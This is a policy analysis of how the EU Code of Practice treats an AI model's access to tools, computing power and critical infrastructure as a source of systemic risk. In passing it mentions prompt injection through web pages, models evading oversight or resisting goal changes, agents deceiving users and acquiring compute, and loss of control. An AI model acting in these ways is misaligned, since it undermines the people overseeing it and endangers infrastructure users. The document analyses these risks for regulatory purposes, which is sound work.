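# Access to tools and critical infrastructure as a source of systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

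## What the Code says about access to tools and infrastructure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter lists factors that might lead to very large-scale harm, including a model's access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems. Those physical systems include critical infrastructure, meaning the assets, networks or systems needed to provide an essential service such as electricity, water or transport.

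### The Act and the Code

The Act has a class for models at or near the frontier of capability, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain (from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build on it and the people who use it). The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Much of the argument about access to tools depends on what "specific to" means in this definition.

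A model can enter this class in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. High-impact capabilities are still the test in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which is current to 27 July 2026 and follows the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

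The provider, the company that makes the model, then has extra duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duty to assess risks extends to "their sources", which is why the Code lists sources. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, explained in a note to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that under Article 56 the Code is to identify the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources.

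Independent experts wrote the Code. Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter. The chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation on the whole Code received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336. The final text came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

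Objective A of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, presents the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act but states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office may therefore still find that a provider that has signed the Code has broken the Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance some other way.

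By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies that make frontier models, so it doesn't cover every signatory. The chairs who drafted it assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In July 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or find another way to limit the duties to frontier models.

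### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The list of sources is in Appendix 1.3 of the chapter. A systemic risk source, in the chapter's glossary, is a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". Samwald and colleagues sort these factors into three lists:

- **Capabilities** are what a model is able to do. There are fourteen, including offensive cyber capabilities, long-horizon planning and the ability to evade human oversight.
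- **Propensities** are what a model tends to do. The ten entries include "hallucinating", discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to having its goals changed.
- **Affordances and other sources** make up the remaining thirteen entries, and access to tools is the first of them.

An affordance is something a model's configuration and surroundings let it do. The glossary doesn't define the word, so this meaning is inferred from how the drafters use it. The heading of the list covers a model's configuration, its properties and the context in which the provider puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* uses the word more concretely in a passage on what evaluators need, which includes "additional affordances" such as the ability to call scripts or operate a browser.

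The thirteen entries are varied. They include access to tools, the number of users, the danger of model theft, and the balance between attackers and defenders in society at large. That balance is hardly an affordance of a model in the ordinary sense, which is presumably why the heading adds "other systemic risk sources". The chairs do not mark which entries are affordances and which are other sources, but access to tools is about as clear an affordance as any on the list.

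### The entry, part by part

Point (1) of Appendix 1.3.3 lists three items in a single line: "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)", "computational power" (for example, letting a model "increase its speed of operations"), and "physical systems including critical infrastructure". An "or" joins the items, so any one of them is enough for the entry to apply.

The chapter does not define "tool". The closest it comes is in the list of capabilities, where using tools includes interacting with hardware or software "that is not part of the model itself". On that reading, a web browser, a company database, an email account and a program that runs code are all tools.

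Other AI models and systems also count as tools. In most of the chapter, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, but the glossary defines "AI model" more broadly, to include every other kind as well. A frontier model that can call on a small, specialised model for designing proteins therefore has access to a tool in the entry's sense. Interactions with other AI systems have their own entry, point (12), which would also cover two companies' AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools) meeting in a market where neither can give the other orders.

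Point (1) concerns the computing power a model can draw on, and the example of speed suggests this means computing power at the time the model runs. The 10^25 threshold, by contrast, counts the arithmetic operations used in training. This reading fits recital (b) of the chapter, in which signatories recognise that an assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "the computing resources available at inference time", meaning when the trained model is run. Point (1) partly overlaps with the next entry in the list, scalability, whose examples are rapid inference and running many copies of a task in parallel.

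Point (1) covers physical systems "including" critical infrastructure, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing an incomplete set that is also the minimum. A signatory that looked at its model's access to robots and laboratory equipment but left out critical infrastructure would therefore have considered less than the entry covers. In point (1), critical infrastructure is something the model is connected to, and a mistake could cause harm without any attacker. Elsewhere, the appendices also treat it as something an attacker might damage, for instance in the description of cyber offence.

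Points (13) and (14) of Appendix 1.3.1 list the capabilities to use tools, including "computer use", and to control physical systems. These capabilities are distinct from access, which depends on what the model is connected to. A model may be able to operate a pump at a waterworks without being connected to one, and an engineer may connect a model that is bad at operating pumps. A model keeps its capabilities wherever it is deployed, but its access can differ between customers. The glossary allows for this by treating versions of a model "with access to different tools" as different versions, so "the model" in a given commitment can mean the version with the connection.

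The entry has little legal force of its own. It contains no ban, so a company does not breach the Code merely by linking a model to the controls of a power station. It also sets no threshold, such as a number of tools or a class of equipment, above which a signatory must act. The Code describes all three lists as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources" for use in identifying risks, and a signatory's obligations come from commitments elsewhere in the chapter. Access is also not one of the four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to identify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

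### Where the wording came from

Governments were linking tool use to physical systems two years before the Code. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies voluntarily committed to give significant attention in their red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) to what follows when systems interact and use tools, including their "capacity to control physical systems". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed on 30 October of that year, extends that phrase to include the capacity to "interfere with critical infrastructure".

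Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage without binding force of its own, uses almost the same words as the White House document. The European Commission's *Recital 110* credits only unnamed "international approaches", but the legislators very likely worked from that document. Both texts refer to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", except that the White House document has a comma after "design". Both lists of risks end with a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, "an entire domain activity or an entire community".

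The same recital mentions tools a second time, in a list of conditions that influence systemic risks. The list includes a model's level of autonomy, "its access to tools, novel or combined modalities, release and distribution strategies" and the potential to remove guardrails. (Modalities are kinds of input and output, such as text or images.) The Code's entry on tools appears to come directly from this list. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) began its list of affordances with four of these conditions, in nearly the same words. The entry on tools then read, in full, "Access to tools (including other models)".

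The Act also considers access to tools when determining whether a model should be designated as one with systemic risk. Recital 111 of the Act includes "the tools it has access to" among the criteria for designation, which Annex XIII sets out. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Access to tools can therefore help bring a model under the systemic-risk rules, while the entry in the Code applies to models already covered by them.

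The second draft of the Code added computing power and physical systems. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. Critical infrastructure probably came from recital 110, which the drafters cite as a legal basis for the taxonomy, but they did not explain why they added it. If so, they also changed the idea, because the recital concerns a capacity to control and interfere, while the draft concerns access. Neither the recital nor the G7 text mentions computing power in this sense.

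In the same draft, the European Commission listed "harm from model control of physical systems" and interference with critical infrastructure among additional risks for signatories to consider. By the third draft, in March 2025, control of physical systems had moved from the lists of risks to the list of capabilities, making it a possible source of risk, alongside a new capability to use tools. Scalability had moved from the capabilities to the affordances, and the handling of several modalities from the affordances to the capabilities. The drafters evidently found it hard to separate what a model can do from what its surroundings allow, though access to tools remained an affordance throughout.

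The third draft, from March 2025, also gave point (1) the wording it kept in the final text of July 2025. The second draft had listed critical infrastructure as an example, after "e.g.". The third draft replaced this with "including", which the European Commission had already defined in the second draft's glossary as introducing a minimum. The chairs' summary of changes mentions only refinements and clarifications, so it is hard to tell whether they meant to make the entry stricter. The neighbouring capability, using tools, changed after the third draft. It had meant interacting with "other software components" and interfaces, and the final text extends it to hardware.

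## The case for making model providers assess access

A model that can only write text depends on a person to act on what it writes. If a chatbot recommends opening the wrong valve, an engineer still has to read the advice, believe it and turn the valve. Connecting the model to the valve removes those steps, so the same mistake can reach the water supply. The case for the Code's entry on access is that a provider who tests a model without considering what it can reach will misjudge how much harm it can do.

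### From access to harm

How much harm a connection allows depends partly on its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model with read-only access to a database can't change the records. The model's output may still mislead someone, though, or pass to a system that can change the records.

Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's tools define its "action space", the set of things it can do in the world. The underlying model determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, but the agent needs suitable tools to turn that inclination into a harmful act. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it can't send emails or move money itself.

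The idea of affordances is older than AI agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) takes its definition from work by Gaver in 1991, which describes affordances as properties of the surroundings that make an action possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2024 definition by Sharkey and colleagues, which covers the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. For example, a model that knows how to manage cloud computing accounts can allocate more computing power to itself only if someone has given it access to such accounts.

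Access does not by itself remove human checks. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read it. Permission to run any code on a machine is much broader, because the system can then act without its user's knowledge. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from a model's capability. The Code also lists human oversight as a separate source of systemic risk. In practice, access and oversight probably tend to change together, because a person who has to approve every action gains little from using an agent. Stein expects review to become more burdensome as general-purpose tools spread. A browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, so a rule that simply allows or blocks the browser can't distinguish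 between them.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt AI systems, warns that a stop command sent a few seconds late may arrive after the harm. Stix and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one where a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to set off further failures, because the setting is complex and there is too little time to respond. They borrow this reasoning from Perrow's 1984 work on accidents and name critical infrastructure as one such setting. However, their evidence on infrastructure is thin. It consists of two published scenarios, one involving large power cuts and the other failures across several critical sectors.

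Finally, many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect all the agents built on it. Stein argues that a single bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. This is a forecast, but the conditions for such failures are developing. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

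Those figures are weak evidence about AI access to waterworks or power stations. They count installations rather than use, and about 90% of the downloads were of packages for software development and other IT work. Stein found few official tools for high-stakes tasks outside finance. The data would not include connections that companies build privately, so the extent of access to infrastructure remains unknown.

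### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a model issues 1,000 commands a day to the pumps and valves of a water utility, and 1 command in 10,000 is seriously wrong. An operator checks the commands and catches 90% of the errors, which leaves an average of one uncaught error every 100 days. If the utility removes the operator, the average rises to one every 10 days. If 200 such utilities do the same, they have a combined average of 20 uncaught errors a day.

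So far, the errors are independent. They happen at different plants and times, and the daily total stays fairly close to 20. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, a day with 40 or more errors would come about once in 50 years. A utility in trouble could usually borrow staff and equipment from its neighbours.

Now suppose that the model works perfectly for 999 days. On the next day, its provider sends all 200 utilities a faulty update, which makes one command in ten seriously wrong until the provider withdraws it that night. The update causes 20,000 errors that day, or 100 at each utility. The average over the 1,000 days is still 20 errors a day, but the worst day is now hundreds of times worse, and no utility can get help from an unaffected neighbour.

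A utility that tracked only its long-run average would see no difference between the two cases. It also couldn't tell from its own records that 199 others were failing at the same moment, whereas the company that sent out the update could find out. Operators would help more here than the 90% figure implies, since someone who sees one wrong command after another is likely to switch the model off.

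The faulty update turns a collection of local accidents into a risk that spreads along the value chain, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. The definition also requires the risk to be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. The example doesn't show this, because the arithmetic would be the same for a mediocre model.

### Linking each risk to a kind of access

"Access to tools" covers everything from a calculator to a chemical plant, so an assessor needs a way to tell which connections matter. Khoo, Foo and Lee developed a method for this at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Their risk register gives each risk's source in the system, how the system fails and the resulting hazard, and pairs the risk with technical controls. For example, access to the web exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which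 an attacker hides instructions on a web page for the agent to follow. Access to files and databases creates the risk that the agent will overwhelm a database with badly written or repeated queries.

Khoo and colleagues use "capabilities" for the actions a system can take with its tools, so their term covers both what the Code calls capability and what it calls access. They group risks by type of action because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many. The same reasoning applies to the Code's entry, since a provider that gave the AI Office a list of product names would reveal much less than one that reported whether its model could spend money, delete data or operate machinery.

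*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on several dimensions, including how far they reach into other systems and how many ways data can get out. A hypothetical agent, meant to be typical of those that use tools, scores highly on both, which places it in the high-risk tier. This example illustrates the reasoning but does not test it, because the agent is not real and its score follows largely from the definition of a tool-using agent.

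These frameworks are mainly for organisations that build or use agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also treat an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems as the first step in complying with EU law, but they assign it to the agent's provider. They explain that the Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately, and that a different company may be responsible for each. The frameworks therefore support assessing access, but they don't establish that the model's provider should do it.

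### Why the model provider

One reason to assess access is that a model can behave differently once it has tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are when they run as chatbots. A provider that tests only the chatbot may therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks cover the risks in the Code, argues that affordances arise from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users rather than from the model alone.

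Efficiency is another reason. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that fixing a problem once, in the model, is sometimes more reliable than having every downstream developer build overlapping safeguards. Their examples, reproducing sensitive training data and generating prohibited content, don't have much to do with access, but the argument seems to carry over to a model that obeys instructions hidden in web pages. Every product built on such a model inherits the weakness, and the provider is best placed to train it away.

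Capability tests also leave much uncertain. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no agreement among researchers on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They recommend that policymakers focus for now on where a system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because people can see and limit those things today. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) likewise warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model that looks safe on general tests may be dangerous because of its tendencies, its setting or the scale of its use.

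Model providers also grant much of the access themselves. Stein records that an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and that Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions to their chatbots in April and August 2025. When a provider adds a tool to its own chatbot, it chooses the tool, sets the default permissions and can test the model and tool together before launch.

The case is weaker when a customer connects the model to tools. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model runs with particular tools in a particular setting. The invented water utility is an example. A provider might foresee that some customers will connect its model to industrial equipment without knowing which pumps they will choose or who will monitor those pumps.

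### What signatories have to do

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider's duties extend roughly as far as what it can foresee. Recital (b) limits the safety and security chapter to providers of models, not of AI systems. But its test of what is reasonably foreseeable still covers the system architecture, other software into which the model may be integrated, and computing power, on the grounds that these influence the model's effects, including whether its safeguards work.

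The glossary also prevents a provider from choosing a convenient version to assess. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the widely used ones. If millions of people use a version with a browser, the provider can't rely on tests of a version without one.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define in advance. They may define these by affordances, for example by testing whenever the model gains a new type of tool. They may also use time, training compute or other markers, but must justify their choice in the document that sets out their safety procedures.

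**Identification and scenarios.** Signatories must complete a full assessment before launch. Under Measure 2.1, they list possible risks, and the examples they must draw on include major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and the entry on access applies at this step. The faulty update closely fits several characteristics that the Code associates with systemic risks: harm that outpaces mitigation, chain reactions, and a small number of events with disproportionate effects. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. A useful scenario for the water utilities would specify what the model controls, who could notice an error and how many sites share the same version.

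The Code's most concrete duty on access concerns evaluation. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, such as "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps.) They must consider the integrations they plan for the model, and also those already used with similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out a similar use of their own model. Gardhouse and colleagues take this to include testing how a model behaves as part of an agent over a sequence of actions, as well as how it answers single requests. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark that tests agents over several turns, reflects the same shift from isolated outputs to "persistent action in an operational environment". The Code accepts simulations as a method, so a provider doesn't need a real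 waterworks to run these tests.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information after launch, including information about the model's affordances. A provider must monitor the model in its own products. For other companies' products, the Code's examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs and watching software repositories for patterns of use. Stein's survey of public tools shows that watching repositories is feasible on a large scale.

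Signatories describe the model's affordances, expected uses and different versions in the Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office how they assessed and reduced the risks. Measure 7.1 requires only a "high-level" description of affordances. Measure 7.2 may prove more useful, because signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A provider could name unsupervised control of industrial equipment as one such condition.

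Signatories must update the report under Measure 7.6 if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. One example is a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools" or more computing power when the model runs. If a provider deliberately makes and releases such a change, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before the release. It may send the update to the AI Office later, normally within five business days of approving it internally.

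If a customer makes the connection, a material change in the model's integrations is also a ground for an update, but the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the change. A provider that adds a browser to its own chatbot would have to complete any update that the change requires before launch, while a utility could have been running its pumps with the model for months before the provider heard about it. For its most capable models, a provider must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, so a provider that adds tools can lose that exemption.

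### Mitigations and discretion

A provider judges whether a risk is acceptable mainly by tiers of capability, and it must reduce an unacceptable risk before going ahead. Several of the safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 are relevant to access. A provider can filter a model's outputs, which could stop a dangerous command before it reaches a pump, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also limit the model to vetted customers at first and offer tools that help others reduce the risks. The measure also lists techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents.

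None of these examples directly limits what the model can reach. Staged access restricts who can use the model, but a vetted customer may still connect it to anything. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system an affordance only if its task requires it, and then only with the minimum permissions. The Code's list is open-ended, so a provider can adopt such limits in its own products. For other companies' products, it would have to rely largely on licences and usage restrictions, which Measure 4.2 mentions as a way to restrict a model's release.

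The provider therefore judges how many scenarios are "appropriate" and whether a new tool changes the model "materially". The glossary limits this freedom somewhat by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the AI Office can ask for the reasoning behind key decisions. The condition that integrations be "known to the Signatory" gives providers an incentive to ask their customers fewer questions, because they may then have fewer set-ups to test. The duty to monitor counteracts this only if the AI Office insists on active monitoring.

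Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use. Providers must decide for themselves whether adding a calendar, or a connection to pump controls, is a material change.

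## The case for looking to capabilities or to operators instead

Some critics would say that a model provider shouldn't make that decision at all. One argument is that harm through a pump connection falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, because a much weaker model could do the same harm. Another is that the operator makes the connection and knows the plant. While the Code was in draft, a civil society group and an AI company also feared that providers would spend their effort on speculative dangers. Most of these critics write about systemic risk or AI agents in general, so applying their arguments to the entry on access takes some inference.

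### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

The legal argument rests on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code repeats this requirement as an essential characteristic of any systemic risk, and Recital 111 of the Act states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The risk that a model sends a wrong command to a water pump doesn't obviously meet this requirement.

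How much the entry on access loses depends on what "specific to" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three readings:

- **The category of risk is specific to the frontier.** Very little would then count as systemic, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk is specific to the frontier.** A risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.
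- **The capability is present at the frontier, but not only there.** Generating text would be enough, so widespread hallucination or discrimination could count.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. The AI Office also assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are unique to the most advanced models. Under this reading, if a weak model and a strong one pose roughly the same risk, the risk isn't systemic, however large it is.

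Suppose two models have the same connection to a company's network. The weaker one breaks into a protected server once in 1,000 attempts, and the frontier model once in 10. The frontier model succeeds 100 times as often, so the risk easily qualifies under the second reading. But neither model could get in without the connection, so the capability can do harm only when the model has access.

With the pumps, by contrast, if the frontier model gets 1 command in 10,000 seriously wrong and the weaker model gets 1 in 1,000 seriously wrong, the risk from each command falls as capability rises. So the pump accident is not a systemic risk on the second reading.

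A defender of the entry could reply that no sensible utility would connect the weaker model. Operators give a capable model more access, at more sites and with less supervision, so total accidents may rise even as the error rate falls. Recital 110 lends this some support, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But the reply depends on a loose reading of "specific to", since the extra danger comes from people's trust in the model. The legal objection is therefore fairly strong for ordinary control accidents but weak for cyberattacks or a loss of control, where a more capable model can do much more with the same connection.

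Hacker and colleagues think the requirement itself is a mistake. In finance, systemic risk has long concerned how failures spread between institutions, rather than the properties of any one of them. One of their categories is the adoption of a single model across critical infrastructure, so that one fault disrupts all of it at once. They would define systemic risk without reference to the frontier, and then decide separately which providers should have the extra duties. Similarly, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that a model below the 10^25 threshold could pose a systemic risk inside critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose none. Both are arguments for changing the Act, since under the current text the entry on access can't cover a small model that runs a power grid.

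### The Code's emphasis on capabilities

Under the Code, signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by looking at model capabilities. Measure 4.1 in the European Commission's final text requires tiers of risk "defined in terms of model capabilities". Signatories may add propensities, risk estimates and "other suitable metrics". Affordances are not on the list, although several other measures include them alongside capabilities and propensities. A template framework by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also defines its tiers by capability. Its sample tier for unacceptable cyber risk describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously.

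Measure 1.3 has a similar gap. Signatories must reassess their safety framework, the document that sets out their procedures, if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The examples include a model with "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" but not a change in access, although such a change is a ground for updating the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, signatories also describe how their future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, but not in affordances. A provider could comply with all these measures and release a model without ever limiting what it may be connected to.

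The Code's wording does, however, leave room to consider access. A risk estimate under Measure 3.4 covers the probability and severity of harm, and estimating the probability of an accident at a waterworks requires assumptions about how the model is connected to it. The Code also allows "other appropriate" criteria if capability tiers don't suit a risk and it isn't one of the four specified systemic risks. An infrastructure accident without an attacker or a loss of control isn't one of the four, so a provider could adopt a criterion about access itself, such as no unsupervised control of safety equipment.

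Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk. Access is one of those sources, although the measure's only example is an improvement in capabilities. In Measure 1.3, changed capabilities are also only an example. The ground for reassessment is that a model's systemic risks have changed materially, and the reassessment must consider how the signatory expects its models to be used over the next 12 months.

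Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories who have doubts about the appendix containing the entry should consider the probability and severity of harm, which favours counting access as a source of systemic risk. But they should also consider the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific to" a model's high-impact capabilities. The Act itself contains the same tension, since recital 110 names access to tools as an influence on systemic risks, and Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's use as well as its development (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

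The most coherent reading of the Code is probably that capability determines whether a risk is systemic, while access affects how large it is. A provider would then have to consider access when estimating a risk, but would not have to include it in its tier definitions.

### Who can see the connection

The practical objection is that a provider can't assess a connection it doesn't know about. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully manage an agent's risks at the level of the model, so the work has to continue during deployment. Model providers have more expertise and money, while the companies that build and use agents know the setting in which the agents work. Gardhouse and colleagues still think some problems are best fixed in the model, so they don't propose leaving the whole task to operators. They also warn that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk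 management onto users who had little practical control. Their analysis builds on a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the Future Society, an AI policy organisation.

"Operator" can also refer to several companies. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes between foundation model providers, companies that fine-tune the models, integrators and deployers. At a waterworks, the integrator might be an engineering firm that connects the model to the controls and sets its permissions. That firm could know more about the model's access than the utility or the model's provider.

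In the third draft of the Code, published by the European Commission, the chairs wrote that additional measures might become necessary for models used in agentic systems. The final text has no separate set of measures for such models.

Moving more of the work to operators would also require giving them more information. CDT Europe, a Brussels-based group that works on human rights in technology policy, complained that the first draft reserved important details for the AI Office. These included a model's design and training process and the methods for finding unsuitable or biased data. It argued that downstream companies couldn't judge whether a model suited their purpose without these details.

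The final Code only partly solves this problem for safety testing. Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A utility might therefore have to decide on a connection without seeing how the provider tested a similar one. Recital (e) of the European Commission's text encourages, but does not require, agreements to share such information with downstream companies.

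### The rules for systems and operators

EU law already regulates AI in infrastructure. Annex III of the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks continuously and design it for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness may include backups and fail-safe plans. For example, an automatic limit on water pressure could prevent harm whatever command the model sends.

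Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the accuracy requirement suits agents, because many of the tasks agents perform, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, have no single correct answer. This is less of a problem for much infrastructure work, where engineers can specify a safe range of pressure or voltage and test whether the system stays within it.

Classification depends on the system's intended use, which is hard to determine for a general-purpose agent. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

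According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus amendments also clarify that a company becomes a system's legal provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant could therefore rule out such uses in its terms and have none of these duties to a utility that adapts the assistant.

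Two other laws bind operators directly. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and water to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, and to report significant incidents. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators that a member state has identified as critical to prepare for a wider range of hazards, such as accidents, natural disasters and sabotage. These duties apply whether or not a model is at the frontier, so they avoid the dispute about "specific to". But neither law sets out how to test an AI model, and a utility may lack the expertise to do so.

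The most immediate reply to the practical objection is that the high-risk duties don't yet apply. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the Council gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date covers the infrastructure uses in Annex III. Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025. Until December 2027, the Act therefore requires a frontier model's provider to assess systemic risks, but its high-risk rules require nothing of the company that builds the model into a water system's safety controls.

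This reply holds only for a limited time, and operators remain subject to cybersecurity and resilience law in the meantime. A more lasting problem is what Carey calls a regulatory "blind spot" between models and systems. The Act imposes little beyond transparency on a general-purpose system unless it counts as high-risk. An agent that orders a utility's chemicals or schedules its repairs might disrupt the water supply without being a safety component.

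Operators also can't see faults that appear at many other sites at once. A sensible division would have the provider test the shared model with the kinds of connection it can foresee, and the operator test the connection at its own plant. The Code is broadly compatible with that division but can impose duties only on the provider.

### Speculative and evidenced risks

The objection about priorities dates from the first draft of November 2024. CDT Europe accepted that the draft's list of systemic risks was not exhaustive, but expected providers to concentrate on the risks it named. The list emphasised cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology in these areas. It considered discrimination much better documented, yet the draft listed it last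 and covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination". The evidence on cyber offence has changed a great deal since then, but the concern about how providers divide limited resources doesn't depend on that example.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, similarly objected in *EU AI Act* (2024) that three of the draft's six categories relied mainly on imagined malicious users. It found "loss of control" speculative and poorly defined. It also feared that the list would favour the largest developers, which had already built their safety policies around these topics and could afford the compliance work.

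Hugging Face still wanted attention paid to access in critical settings. The first category in its alternative list was inappropriate deployment in those settings, such as flawed AI-generated code causing an outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. It also argued that choices about training data and deployment usually matter more than small gains in performance. That is close to the reasoning behind the Code's entry on access, although Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to lead the work and developers to supply them with information.

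The final text met several of these requests in part:

| Comment on the first draft | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Add sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (CDT Europe) | Both are examples that signatories must draw on when listing possible risks |
| Add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance (CDT Europe) | Privacy is an example; mass surveillance is not |
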